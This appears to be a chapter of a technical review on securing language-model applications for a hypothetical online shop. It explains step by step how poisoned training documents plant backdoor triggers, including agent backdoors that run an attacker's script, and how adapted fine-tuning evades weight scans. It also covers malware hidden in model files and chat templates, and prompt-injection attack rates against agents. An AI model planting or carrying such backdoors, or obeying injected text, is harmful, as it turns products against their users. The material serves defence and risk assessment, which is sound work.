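A November 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues tests the access argument against research on language models that companies offer as a service. Searches of four databases returned 2,316 records, or 1,487 without duplicates. After screening, the reviewers kept 91 studies and added 29 by following references and running extra searches. Each study had to include an experiment or a formal proof. The final set contains 52 studies of attacks, 50 of defences and 18 measurement studies.

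The reviewers recorded whom each defence protects against, what kind of guarantee it gives and whether a customer can deploy it without the provider's cooperation. They also recorded whether each defence's inventors had tried it on a large enough model, on a production service and against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Customers can deploy 20 of the 50 defences on their own, while the other 30 need the provider's cooperation.

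| Type of defence | What it does | Total | Customer can deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic inference | Runs the model without revealing the input to the provider | 8 | 0 |
| Hardware isolation | Protects data or weights inside secured processors | 2 | 0 |
| Isolation in the serving software | Protects stored data from other customers or server operators | 2 | 0 |
| Verifiable serving | Checks which model answered or how much it processed | 4 | 1 |
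| Differential privacy | Limits what outputs reveal about individual records | 5 | 2 |
| Prompt sanitisation | Removes or disguises sensitive text before sending it | 5 | 5 |
| Model hardening | Changes the model or its way of generating text to resist attacks | 8 | 1 |
| Input and output checks | Filter or mark text around the model | 8 | 7 |
| Architectural isolation | Restricts what untrusted text can influence | 4 | 4 |
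| Watermarks and fingerprints | Help to trace outputs or stolen models | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **50** | **20** |

The 20–30 split depends heavily on the threat model, which includes dishonest providers and resellers. These might read customers' data, substitute a cheaper model or overstate how much text they processed. Of the 50 defences, 20 protect against such a provider. Customers can deploy only six of these without the provider's help: the five kinds of prompt sanitisation and a statistical test of the model's identity. If a customer trusts its provider, only the other 30 defences are relevant, and it can deploy 14 of them.

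Customers are in an even better position against manipulation of the model's behaviour, which includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. They can deploy 12 of the 20 defences against it. For hostile content that an application retrieves, such as the shop's tickets, they can deploy seven out of ten.

Some evidence supports the concern about dishonest providers. The statistical test compares a service's answers with answers from the published weights. In a 2024 trial on commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models, 11 of 31 endpoints gave measurably different answers. A difference doesn't prove bad faith, since a service might have compressed the model to save money without thinking it mattered. Customers of a closed model have no published weights to compare against, so they can only check whether the service has changed over time.

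The reviewers' selection of studies probably also makes the customer's share look too small. They aimed to cover most topics comprehensively and searched specifically for work on dishonest providers, but they included only representative studies on manipulation of the model's behaviour, where the literature is much larger. If the review had included three and a half times as many behavioural defences, with the same share deployable by customers, customers could deploy exactly half of the total.

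The review leaves out many everyday controls. None of the 50 defences protects against resource exhaustion or an attacker in the supply chain, and general cloud security was outside the review's scope. The count therefore excludes simple request limits, although any application team can set them. Deployability was also among the judgements on which the two coders agreed least.

The count doesn't measure how well the defences work, either. Only 15 of the 50 were tested on a production service. Of the 20 behavioural defences, five were tested against a full adaptive attack, seven against a partial one and eight against none. Zhou and colleagues conclude that later attackers have bypassed most defences that rely on a model to recognise hostile text. Most of the customer's input and output checks are defences of this kind. The four kinds of architectural isolation don't rely on a model in this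 way, but they can't handle tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the next step.

### Three claims about deployment

People who say that security happens mostly at deployment may mean that most of what an application team can do is at that stage, that most available defences apply at that stage, or that the defences applied then matter most. Each claim needs different evidence.

The claim about what an application team can do has good support. Of the 20 defences that customers can deploy, 19 are added around a model without retraining it. The exception, Jatmo, fine-tunes a model for a single task. Google's lists also support the claim, since nearly all of the nine controls they leave to a hosted-model customer belong to the application. The claim is partly true by definition, because a team that receives a finished model can only act on it afterwards. However, the team still has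 to choose the supplier beforehand, and the claim is weaker if the team fine-tunes the model.

Roughly 40 of the 50 defences in this set of studies are at deployment in the sense that they work while the model is handling requests. Only about ten change the model's training or weights. But slightly more than half of those 40 run in the provider's part of the service, where the application team cannot install them. The application team therefore does not control most of the defences, at least for a customer who wants protection from the provider too.

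Counting defences cannot show that deployment defences matter most. Batzolis and colleagues argue that the most consequential and least reversible security decisions concern the model itself, and that deployment controls alone can seldom repair a compromise at that stage. They also warn that an organisation can meet every deployment requirement while depending on upstream decisions that nobody has verified. However, their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often upstream compromises happen or how much harm they do.

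The two break-in tests give some support to the other side. The second product, a platform for building agents, let users run their own code through a debugging interface without involving the model, so a safer model would not have prevented this. But the testers were examining applications and platforms, so they were very unlikely to find a flaw in the training data. Two products are also a very small sample, and the platform's provider, not the teams building on it, had to fix its weaknesses.

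How much each stage matters depends on the attack. The shop's cap on refunds limits its losses whether a hostile ticket or a backdoor in the model triggers the payment. But if a backdoor makes the assistant give false safety advice about a product, the cap doesn't help, and the shop can only try to catch the false advice by checking the assistant's answers.

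## Checking models and data that come from suppliers

A team that receives a finished model cannot clean the training data, but it can check the files, ask the supplier how it made them, and decide what to do if the answers are poor. The value of each check depends on what an attacker changed. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for, from hidden behaviour in the weights, which contain no code to scan.

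### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. An attacker can use this process to plant a backdoor:

1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and a behaviour that should follow it.
2. The attacker writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger, and publishes them where the provider is likely to collect them.
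3. The provider trains on these documents along with everything else. Almost no other text contains the trigger, so little in the clean data teaches the model to continue it differently.
4. Once the model is in use, the attacker types the trigger or hides it in something the model reads.

Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a test exposes the backdoor only if one of its questions contains the trigger. Adding ordinary questions to the test barely helps, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion three-token triggers. Microsoft found that a fragment or garbled version of the trigger often activates the backdoor too, which makes the search somewhat easier.

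### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

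The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller models and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

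To measure success, they had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unlikely each token is, so random text scores high. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in all four model sizes, while 100 documents never worked reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

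Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples for Llama rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

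The main result has limits. The backdoor makes models produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also put the poisoned documents into the dataset themselves. Anthropic considers getting documents into the dataset the attacker's main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making the page longer.

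### Harmful behaviour and larger models

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a harmful backdoor survives post-training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

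They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear on a computer at the targeted company without the attacker putting it there. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

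| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Unpoisoned models never issued the command, and poisoned ones almost never did so without the trigger. Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on these tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

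The poisoned documents behind these figures looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change that mentioned in passing which command belongs to which path. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked much worse, reaching only 3.2 percent with the file-path trigger in the largest model. The more effective poison is also less conspicuous, so a provider's filter has little to detect.

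However, at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, this attack used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with so few documents, so the number needed for a reliable attack of this kind remains unknown.

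Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. In the agent experiment, they were. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the opposite after post-training, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the poison's effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. Their poison made models favour one name over another, while the poison in the agent experiment made them run a command, which may explain the different results.

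For models as large as 70 billion parameters, the evidence comes from poisoned fine-tuning. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six chat models. With the strongest trigger of each kind, the 70-billion-parameter model labeled 96 percent of harmful messages as safe but answered only 40 percent of harmful requests. An attempt to make its answers hostile mostly failed. The attacks' success rates showed no clear pattern with model size. None of these studies poisoned the pretraining of a model above 13 billion parameters, so estimates of the risk for the largest models are still extrapolations.

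### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A team that has a model's weights can search for a backdoor trigger. Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, prompts a model with the markers that normally frame a conversation. This makes the model repeat fragments of its training data, and backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from these fragments and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable.

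*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. According to AI News, the scanner cannot repair models, so a team that gets a warning usually has to discard the model.

This approach is weaker when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner, not the complete tool.

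Another method is to try many candidate triggers and count how often each causes the unwanted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens on each model, and the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because they included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used during poisoning. Three methods that had to construct the trigger themselves never found it.

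They also noticed that, as a side effect, average scores on general benchmarks moved by up to about 2.5 points and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to ten points. They measured these changes against a clean version of the same fine-tuned model, which a customer rarely has.

An attacker who knows how a model will be scanned for backdoors can try to evade the scan. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When the attacker adapted the fine-tuning to hide from the scan, it recovered none of 16. A clean scan is therefore much stronger evidence against a simple backdoor than against a carefully hidden one.

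### Tampering in distribution

Some attackers put malicious code in the files around a model's weights instead of changing the weights themselves. Hive Security describes two common ways to do this. Model files in the pickle format can contain instructions that a computer runs when it opens them. A model's online repository can also include code, which the loading software runs if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option.

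In November 2026, a fake Llama model contained code that stole passwords and keys before the software had read any weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The same account then published a model with no weights at all, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The platform disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company that discovered them knew of no real victims.

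Leaving the option off helps only if the loading software enforces that setting. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a widely used library that let a malicious repository run its code anyway. Teams therefore have to patch the libraries as well as check the model. Providers face a similar problem earlier, because a compromised package in their data-cleaning software could silently alter the training data.

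Attackers can also abuse the chat template, a small script in a model file that arranges each prompt before the model processes it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of them had a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models does not read. The program was inactive until November 26, when the publisher changed the template. After that, the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). Whenever a user typed "What is", the other three models instructed coding agents to download and run a script.

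Five models out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, but a scan for malicious files presumably misses backdoors in the weights.

Substituting a fake model is simpler still. In May 2026, an attacker copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word into a fake repository, according to infosecge. An intruder in the platform's systems could instead replace the genuine file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a break-in that July which exposed internal datasets and credentials, although the company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models.

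### What signatures, hashes and inventories prove

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature links that fingerprint to whoever holds a secret key. Version pinning makes software use one exact version instead of the newest. A bill of materials lists the models, datasets and libraries that went into a product.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
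|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one the hash came from | Whether that file was safe |
| Valid signature | The holder of the key signed this exact file | Whether the signer is honest, kept the key safe or used clean data |
| Pinned version | The team is still using the version it chose | Whether that version was safe, and whether it now lacks a security fix |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier lists as components | Whether the list is true and complete |

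If a provider unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents and signs the resulting model, every customer's signature check will succeed even though the model contains a backdoor. The check shows only that nobody replaced the file after it was signed. Similarly, hashes of training data can show that somebody altered a web page after the provider listed it, but not that the page was harmful from the start.

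A hash printed beside the download link is weak evidence that a file is unaltered, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. OWASP's *Development-time threats* warns that a model consists of several files, including configuration and code, and that a change to any of them can be malicious. A signature on the weights alone would not reveal a change to a separate chat template.

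If a team using either of the two models with the dormant Windows program had pinned a version from before November 26, it would have kept the hidden program but never received the instruction to start it. Pinning the version after that date would have preserved the attack. Pinning therefore works best when the team has tested the version it pins and reviews updates before accepting them.

A bill of materials is mainly useful after somebody discovers a poisoned dataset or a flawed library, because the team can use it to find which of its products contain the problem component. It does not prevent such problems by itself.

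### Asking a supplier for evidence

File checks cannot show how a provider made its model, so the team has to ask. The following procedure works for any supplier:

1. Identify the exact model version and everyone who has handled it. A downloaded model may have passed from its original provider through somebody who fine-tuned it and somebody else who compressed it.
2. Work out the worst thing a backdoor could do in this particular product. The answer determines how much evidence is enough.
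3. Request the evidence in the table below.
4. Check whether each answer concerns this version, who verified it, and which attack it would have revealed.
5. For each gap, accept the risk, add a mitigation or change supplier.

| Request | A useful answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | A list of sources, versions, hashes and processing steps | A general statement about quality |
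| Who could alter the data or the weights? | Named roles, access logs and signed checkpoints | A security certificate that does not cover training |
| How did you look for backdoors? | The methods, triggers and behaviours tried, and what they tend to miss | Scores on general benchmarks |
| When does the model change? | Fixed versions and advance notice | Updates without notice |
| Will you tell us about a compromise? | A contractual duty with a deadline | A contact address |

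The first two requests draw on the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), which recommends recording this information for fine-tuning and evaluation data too. Many providers will probably refuse to show the full list to an ordinary customer. An independent auditor's report on the list is a reasonable substitute if the report names the model version and describes what the auditor examined. OWASP also suggests looking at a supplier's reputation, its handling of reported vulnerabilities and its willingness to cooperate with audits, but warns that all these records depend on the supplier's honesty.

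A team can reasonably accept a gap when a backdoor could do little harm, or when closing the gap would cost more than the harm would. It should write down what is missing and when it will ask for it again.

A mitigation is the better choice when the team can limit the damage without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend this for agents because the provider cannot guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command, which other software can inspect or hold for a person's approval before it runs.

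Changing supplier is worth the trouble when the possible harm is serious, the team's own controls cannot limit it, and a competitor offers better evidence. If no competitor does, switching may achieve nothing, because another provider may have trained on many of the same web pages and may disclose just as little. Switching helps most when the problem is specific to one supplier, for example when the publisher is anonymous or the supplier refuses to report incidents.

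### The shop assistant, hosted and downloaded

If the online shop rents a hosted model, it can't hash the model file or scan the weights. Its evidence is the provider's answers, any audit reports and the contract. It can choose a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and rerun its tests when that version changes. These tests would catch many accidental changes in behaviour, but not a backdoor whose trigger they don't include.

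The shop's assistant cannot run commands, so a backdoor in the model could not carry out the download-and-run attack. A trigger in a customer's message could still cause a refund or an email. If the provider gives good answers about access and incidents but refuses to discuss its training data, the shop could reasonably accept that gap with refunds capped and email restricted. False safety advice needs a different safeguard, such as showing customers the approved safety page instead of letting the model write the advice.

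With a downloaded model, the shop can check much more:

- It downloads the model from the original provider's account, and compares the signature or hash with one it obtained elsewhere.
- It prefers a format that stores no executable code, leaves `trust_remote_code` off, and reads the chat template.
- It opens the file for the first time on an isolated machine with no passwords, customer data or internet access.
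- It runs a malware scanner and a backdoor scanner, then records and pins the versions of the model and its libraries.

If the shop finds a smaller, "uncensored" copy from an unknown publisher, it should choose the original provider's release instead. The copy may be harmless, but it adds a supplier who offers no evidence, and a better-known source has an equivalent.

A clean result from the backdoor scanner is most informative for models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size in its published tests. Even then, a trigger could be a phrase that customers use every day. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) is about backdoors that make an agent leak data through its tools, and the shop's assistant has an order database and an email tool. So the shop would need the same limits on refunds and email as with the hosted model. It also needs separate protection for its own tickets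 and help pages.

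## What model providers can do about prompt injection, and what remains

A cap on refunds limits what a hostile ticket can cost the shop, but it would be better if the assistant ignored the ticket. Only the model provider can train it to do that. Anthropic's 2026 tests show large improvements, but most attacks still succeed in some settings.

### Why instructions and data share one sequence

NIST's comparison with SQL injection fits the cause of prompt injection better than the remedy. In SQL injection, a database runs a visitor's text as a command. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it, such as "find the orders for this email address", and sends the address separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the address, so it can only compare the address with stored ones, whatever the visitor typed.

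A language model has no such gap. Before each reply, the application joins the system prompt, the customer's question, the retrieved tickets and any tool results into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts a likely next token from everything before it, adds that token to the sequence and repeats. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also tokens and influence the prediction in the same way as a ticket's text. Nothing in the calculation guarantees that the markers will outweigh that text.

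In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the parameterised query. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the shop, that means assuming anyone who can write a ticket might get to use the refund tool.

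Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, gave the same diagnosis at a conference in June 2026. He said that models have no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Training a model to rank instructions

Providers can still make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. One method is to teach it an order of authority, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list among the defences as an "instruction hierarchy". Typically the provider's rules come first, then the application's system prompt, then the user's messages. Text from documents and tools has no authority.

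The provider teaches this ranking during post-training, using conversations in which the sources conflict. For example, the system prompt might limit the assistant to questions about customer orders, while a retrieved page tells it to do something else. The provider scores answers higher when they follow the system prompt instead of the page. After many such examples, the model tends to treat an instruction in a document as information about the document rather than a command to follow.

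This training works only if the application labels its text correctly. If the shop's developers paste customer tickets into the system prompt, the model will probably give them the same rank as the shop's own rules, and the provider cannot correct that.

Even with correct labels, the model can't always tell which instructions to follow. A help page may say that the assistant should ask for an order number before discussing a refund, which is what the shop wants. A hostile ticket containing an instruction in the same style can arrive through the same retrieval tool. Ranking by source also helps less against direct injection, because users are supposed to give instructions. It protects the system prompt's rules from the user, but the model has to judge any instruction those rules don't cover.

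### Training on attack examples

The other kind of training uses successful attacks. Human testers or automated programs write injections, and the provider adds the ones that work to the training examples, each paired with a response that completes the user's task and ignores the injection. The testers then attack the retrained model, and the provider repeats the process with whatever they find.

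A model trained this way can resist variations on attacks it has seen, but nobody can be sure how it will respond to an unfamiliar one. Too much of this training could make the model ignore legitimate instructions, so the provider also has to test the model on ordinary tasks. David C describes all such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

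### Classifiers that the provider runs

A provider can also put classifiers around the model, which are programs that sort text or actions into categories such as safe and suspicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes two:

- A "prompt injection probe" inspects what a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, and flags apparent injections before the model acts on them.
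- A second classifier inspects the action that the model proposes, and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

Anthropic's "auto mode" combines two classifiers, one that looks for hostile text and one that looks at the action, so an attack has to get past both. Because the second classifier looks at the action, it can help even when the first misses the hostile text.

An application team can install its own filters, but a provider sees attacks on many customers and can update its classifiers for all of them at once. However, the provider doesn't know which actions are normal in a particular shop. Anthropic describes the probes as safeguards in its own agent products, so a team that builds on the model should ask whether the probes also cover API requests.

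Classifiers can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking, which passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, this safeguard sent 95 percent of the requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 percent of those, but on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the hacking safeguard had apparently made the agent more vulnerable to prompt injection. The comparison probably overstates Fable 5.1's advantage somewhat, since the safeguard chose which requests each model received, and the ones it passed on may have contained the more aggressive attacks. In a different test, Opus 4.8 did no worse than Fable 5.1. Still, teams can't assume that the model they select will be the one that processes a hostile ticket.

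### Success rates from 2026

Anthropic published the figures below in September 2026. In each scenario, an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful during a task. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Computer use" means operating a computer through its screen, as a person would.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
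|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The safeguard that passes requests to older models was on in every test. The first three tests otherwise used only the probes, and the browsing test used both classifiers.

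In both coding tests, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But they made little difference to how many scenarios the stronger attacker could break into with 200 attempts. This attacker had unusual advantages, because Gray Swan, the security company that built it, had trained it on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that they risk detection with every attempt.

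The browsing result has the opposite weakness. Testers developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them, so the test mainly shows whether known attacks still work. The sample of 110 scenarios is also fairly small. Even if they were a random selection of real situations, a result of zero out of 110 means that up to about 2.7 percent of such situations could be vulnerable (at 95 percent confidence).

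A benchmark from Gray Swan allows some comparison between companies. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker's chance of success was 0.1 percent with one attempt, 0.7 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2 percent against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent against most of the others. The Claude models ran without the injection probes. The other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have had extra protection.

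These figures are already one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.

Robustness doesn't always improve from one version to the next. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar setbacks.

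### Why figures from different tests don't form a ranking

A ranking of models by published rates would depend mostly on the tests. Anthropic's coding results show how easily the order of three models can change. The figures are the shares of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
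| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The models rank differently in each column, although the company, the scenarios and the number of attempts are the same. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 is the most robust model without probes, but Fable 5.1 is more robust once they are on.

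A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8 percent for the same model and number of attempts. By then it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun to include answers from the older models that take over some requests.

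Attackers can also tailor their attacks to one model. Models that serve as targets in Gray Swan's public competitions tend to do worse on the resulting attacks, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. In a 2025 study that Anthropic cites, Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection can get past them.

Published rates are most useful for comparing models within a single test, with the same attacker, number of attempts and safeguards. The test should also resemble the product. The shop's assistant reads text and calls tools, so the closest published result is probably the tool-use part of Gray Swan's benchmark, where Fable 5.1's rate rounded to 0.0 percent after 15 attempts. That makes Fable 5.1 a reasonable candidate for the shop, but the benchmark doesn't measure how the model will handle a ticket written by someone who has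 studied the shop's assistant.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try more than once, so a 1 percent success rate per attempt understates the risk. If the attempts are independent, the probability that 100 in a row all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, which leaves the attacker about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In general, for a success rate of p and n attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

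Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of very strong attacks on an older model after one, ten and 100 attempts. The middle column below shows the results of applying the formula to the one-attempt rate.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
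| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rate grows more slowly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks would always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. The average success rate would still be 1 percent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would have only a 1 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 63 percent if every scenario were equally vulnerable. Anthropic's browsing test shows a milder version of the same effect. The 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards all came from ten scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have succeeded in about 26 scenarios.

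This is little comfort to the owner of a weak scenario. A shop can't use an average over other people's products to determine in advance whether its own assistant is hard to attack.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The hundredth attempt then has a 10.9 percent chance, and the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts rises to about 99.8 percent. So the simple formula can overestimate the risk from an attacker who repeats the same attacks and underestimate the risk from one who improves them.

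Attempts on different victims are also linked. Anthropic describes an attacker sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents all run the same model and software, a message that works on one will probably work on many others. The average number of successes may be the same as with independent attempts, but the successes are more likely to come all at once. This matters more to a provider or platform with thousands of customers than to any one customer.

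### The agent attacks of July 2026

Reports from July 2026 show that products already in use were still vulnerable to attack. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a test of seven popular AI browsers, whose built-in agents can read pages and act on them. Researchers tricked the agents in four of the seven into handing over personal data.

Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in different ways within about ten days. Adversa AI, a security company, lists the subjects as Claude for Chrome, the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, browser extensions, and memory poisoning, which means planting false or hostile text in what an agent remembers between conversations.

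The flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, was in the software around the model. The extension waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was real. The company Manifold Security found that another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. Training the model to resist injections would not have fixed this, because the request appeared to come from the user. The fix belongs in the extension's code, so it is Anthropic's job as the application's builder, even though Anthropic also trained the model.

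OpenAI's agent-building tool for companies had a problem of this kind. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an attacker could have used a single phishing link to create malicious agents.

In August, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five browser agents, including ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Notebookcheck reports that an ordinary email, calendar invitation or social media link was enough, and that the victim did not have to click anything. Zenity needed to find only one attack that worked, so its demonstrations prove that an attack is possible but give no success rate. They therefore don't contradict Anthropic's zero out of 110 on a benchmark that measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked.

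### How far an application team can rely on the model

There is a good case that models have improved enough to matter. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and the attacker had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6 percent of cases. By September, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.07 percent per attempt, with successes in two of 14 scenarios. The earlier 78.6 percent equals 11 of 14, which matches the number of scenarios in the September test. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, and some of Fable 5.1's requests went to an older model, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from the test alone.

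A lower attack success rate is especially valuable when someone is monitoring for attacks. Suppose the shop notices one in every 100 failed attempts and immediately blocks the attacker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is p / (p + 0.01(1 − p)). That is about 96 percent at February's rate and about 7 percent at September's. Even this weak monitoring becomes useful when the attacker needs hundreds of attempts.

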